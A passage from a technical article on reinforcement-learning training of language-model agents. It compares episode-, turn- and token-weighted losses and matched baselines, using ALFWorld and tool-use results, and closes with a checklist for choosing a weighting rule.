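Bai et al. and *Outcome-Mass Alignment* compared roughly the same two kinds of weighting. Giving each episode equal weight made attempts on websites longer without affecting success, but it made the agent more successful on household tasks.

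The trade-off is the same as for single responses. Dividing by a constant preserves the true policy gradient on average, but a few long episodes can make the updates noisy. Weighting episodes equally limits the influence of long episodes but distorts what the agent learns.

The harm from that distortion may depend on how an attempt can end. If success is the only way to finish early, every failure lasts until the turn limit. Dividing by the number of turns then reduces every failure's penalty by the same factor, so it can't favour slow failures over quick ones. It still favours quick successes, which most designers would welcome. ALFWorld is close to this case. A web agent can also end an attempt early by submitting a wrong answer, so it can fail early or late, and the divisor favours failing late.

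This could explain why equal weighting helped on ALFWorld but had a drawback on websites, though that is a guess because the two studies also used different models, inputs and training systems. Even on ALFWorld, dividing by tokens lets a failing agent dilute its penalty by writing more in each turn.

If a direct route and a detour both earn a reward of 1, the true policy gradient favours neither. A constant divisor preserves this, so an agent trained with one may keep taking detours. Equal weighting favours the direct route, but only as a side effect of the averaging. A designer who wants direct routes can instead subtract a penalty for each turn from the reward.

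### Matching the baseline to the loss

Changing how the loss treats episodes can also make the baseline wrong. If the loss gives episode i a total weight of vᵢ, the weighted advantages add up to zero only when the baseline is

b = Σᵢ vᵢRᵢ / Σᵢ vᵢ

The baseline should therefore average rewards with the same weights that the loss uses. For the ALFWorld pair, with rewards of 1 and 0, this gives:

| What counts equally in the loss | Matching baseline | Net weight if b is 0.5 |
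|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 0.5 | 0 |
| Turns | 0.219 | −0.28 |
| Tokens | 0.205 | −0.29 |

The effect of a mismatched baseline depends on the divisor. If the code divides by episode length, a baseline b that differs from the success rate q brings back the term (q − b) ∇E[1/T], which pushes both successes and failures towards shorter or longer episodes. The baseline should therefore be the plain average over episodes. With a constant divisor, the matching baseline is the length-weighted average, and it only reduces noise, as it does for single responses.

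*CWM* (2025), Meta's report on a language model for code, uses this combination. It divides the summed loss by the maximum number of tokens, omits the division by the standard deviation, and weights the average reward by length because longer attempts fail more often. In its coding and mathematics tasks, the reward is 1 for a correct solution and −1 for an incorrect one. With these rewards, the ALFWorld pair would have a plain average of 0 and a length-weighted average of −0.59. Each token would get a weight of 1.59 in the success and −0.41 in the failure, so the total weights of the two attempts would cancel.

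*LegalOne* (2026), which describes a family of models for legal reasoning, also uses a length-weighted baseline and argues that the plain average penalises long wrong answers too heavily. This is a reasonable point about the total weight in a batch, but it doesn't bias the average update, because under a pooled average the plain baseline gives long and short wrong answers the same weight per token. *LegalOne* also mentions that the change reduces noise, which is the stronger reason for making it.

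A length-weighted baseline is flawed if it includes the episode being scored. With one success and one failure, each token in the failure gets a weight of minus the success's share of all tokens, so the penalty per token shrinks as the failure gets longer. The two episodes have total weights of equal size, as if the code had divided by length.

Larger groups weaken this effect. *CWM* uses eight attempts per task. If four succeed in 10 turns and four fail in 20, with rewards of 1 for success and 0 for failure and the same number of tokens in every turn, the baseline is 1/3. Doubling the length of one failure lowers the baseline to 0.286, which reduces that failure's penalty per token by 14%. Dividing by episode length would have halved the penalty. Computing the baseline from only the other episodes in the group removes the problem.

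Meta's team also used a simpler baseline in its early software-engineering runs. For each task, it used the model's pass rate from the previous round of training. The model then needed only one attempt per task, and an episode's length couldn't affect its own baseline. The team found this faster but returned to group averages for the final run, partly because it expected them to have a higher performance ceiling.

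*Outcome-Mass Alignment* tested each correction alone and provides the clearest evidence that the baseline and the loss interact. The table shows the paper's ALFWorld success rates beside the net weight that each version gives the pair of 14-turn and 50-turn episodes, before dividing by the standard deviation.

| Rewards averaged over | Loss averaged over | Net weight of the pair | Success, 3 billion | Success, 1.5 billion |
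|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rows | Tokens | −0.01 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| Episodes | Tokens | −0.29 | 61.7 | 38.3 |
| Rows | Episodes | +0.28 | 77.3 | 76.6 |
| Episodes | Episodes | 0 | 81.2 | 82.8 |

The two original errors nearly cancel, as in the small example given with the gradient audit, so correcting only one leaves a net weight. Correcting only the reward statistics reduced success from 74.2% to 61.7% for the larger model and from 73.4% to 38.3% for the smaller. In the two later runs with the larger model, the drop was smaller, with average success of 66.8% compared with 70.3%.

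A natural explanation is that too much negative weight disrupts training, as Fan and colleagues argue. This is an inference, since none of these runs varied only the net weight. A mismatch alone can't fully explain the results, because the version with excess positive weight did better than the original. That version should also push the agent towards shorter episodes, which would do little harm on a benchmark where short episodes are usually successful. A direct test would keep the token-weighted loss and change only the baseline, in small steps.

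*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) works out the effect of the reward statistics when the code also divides by the standard deviation. Let q be the share of attempts that succeed and Δ the average number of turns in a failure divided by the average in a success. Counting turns instead of episodes changes the average reward from q to

q / (q + (1 − q)Δ)

It also multiplies the advantages of successes by √Δ and divides those of failures by √Δ. For the ALFWorld pair, Δ is 3.57, so advantages of +1 and −1 become +1.89 and −0.53. Summed over the success's 14 turns and the failure's 50 turns, the advantages are equal in size and cancel out.

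Advantages that balance over whole episodes may not balance over every kind of token. In the paper's main experiment, a 3-billion-parameter model learned to solve mathematics problems by running code. Failed attempts contained more tool-call tokens per turn than successful ones. As a result, tool calls had a negative net weight in 404 of 500 training batches, even though the advantages balanced over turns. In 368 of the 500 batches, the net weight on tool calls was positive when episodes were weighted equally and negative with a token average.

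During the same run, the average share of the model's tool calls that ran successfully fell from 69% in the first 200 steps to 48% in the remaining 300. Accuracy peaked at 39% and ended at 27%. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* attributes the decline partly to negative weight on tool calls, including calls that worked but belonged to attempts that later failed.

The proposed remedy adds the same amount to the advantage of every tool-call token for a prompt when the average of those advantages is negative. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the full method reached an average accuracy of 33.2%, which fell to 30.3% without this correction. The comparison supports the method but, like the ALFWorld results, only makes excess negative weight a plausible cause of the trouble. It doesn't isolate that cause, because the correction applies only to tool-call tokens and so also rewards the agent for calling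 tools.

### Choosing a rule

1. Label every row with its episode, then compare the turns and tokens in successes and failures on the same task. If the lengths are nearly equal, the choice of loss average matters little, so go straight to step 5.
2. If failures are longer and the agent can fail early, for example by submitting a wrong answer, use a constant divisor. Set it near the current average length so that the change doesn't also alter the size of the updates.
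3. If failures are longer because only success ends an episode early, try equal weight per episode and compare it with the constant divisor. Watch for responses that get longer within each turn.
4. If many long episodes are successes that took detours, decide whether directness is part of the goal. If it is, charge for turns in the reward or remove features that the task doesn't need. Equal weighting may also help, but test it on tasks the agent has already learned.
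5. Match the baseline to the loss. Use the plain average over episodes if every episode has equal weight, and the turn-weighted average if every turn does. With a constant divisor or a token average, use the token-weighted average of the other episodes in the group. The plain average also works there but is noisier.
6. Change the baseline and the loss together, and run several seeds of both the old and the new combination.
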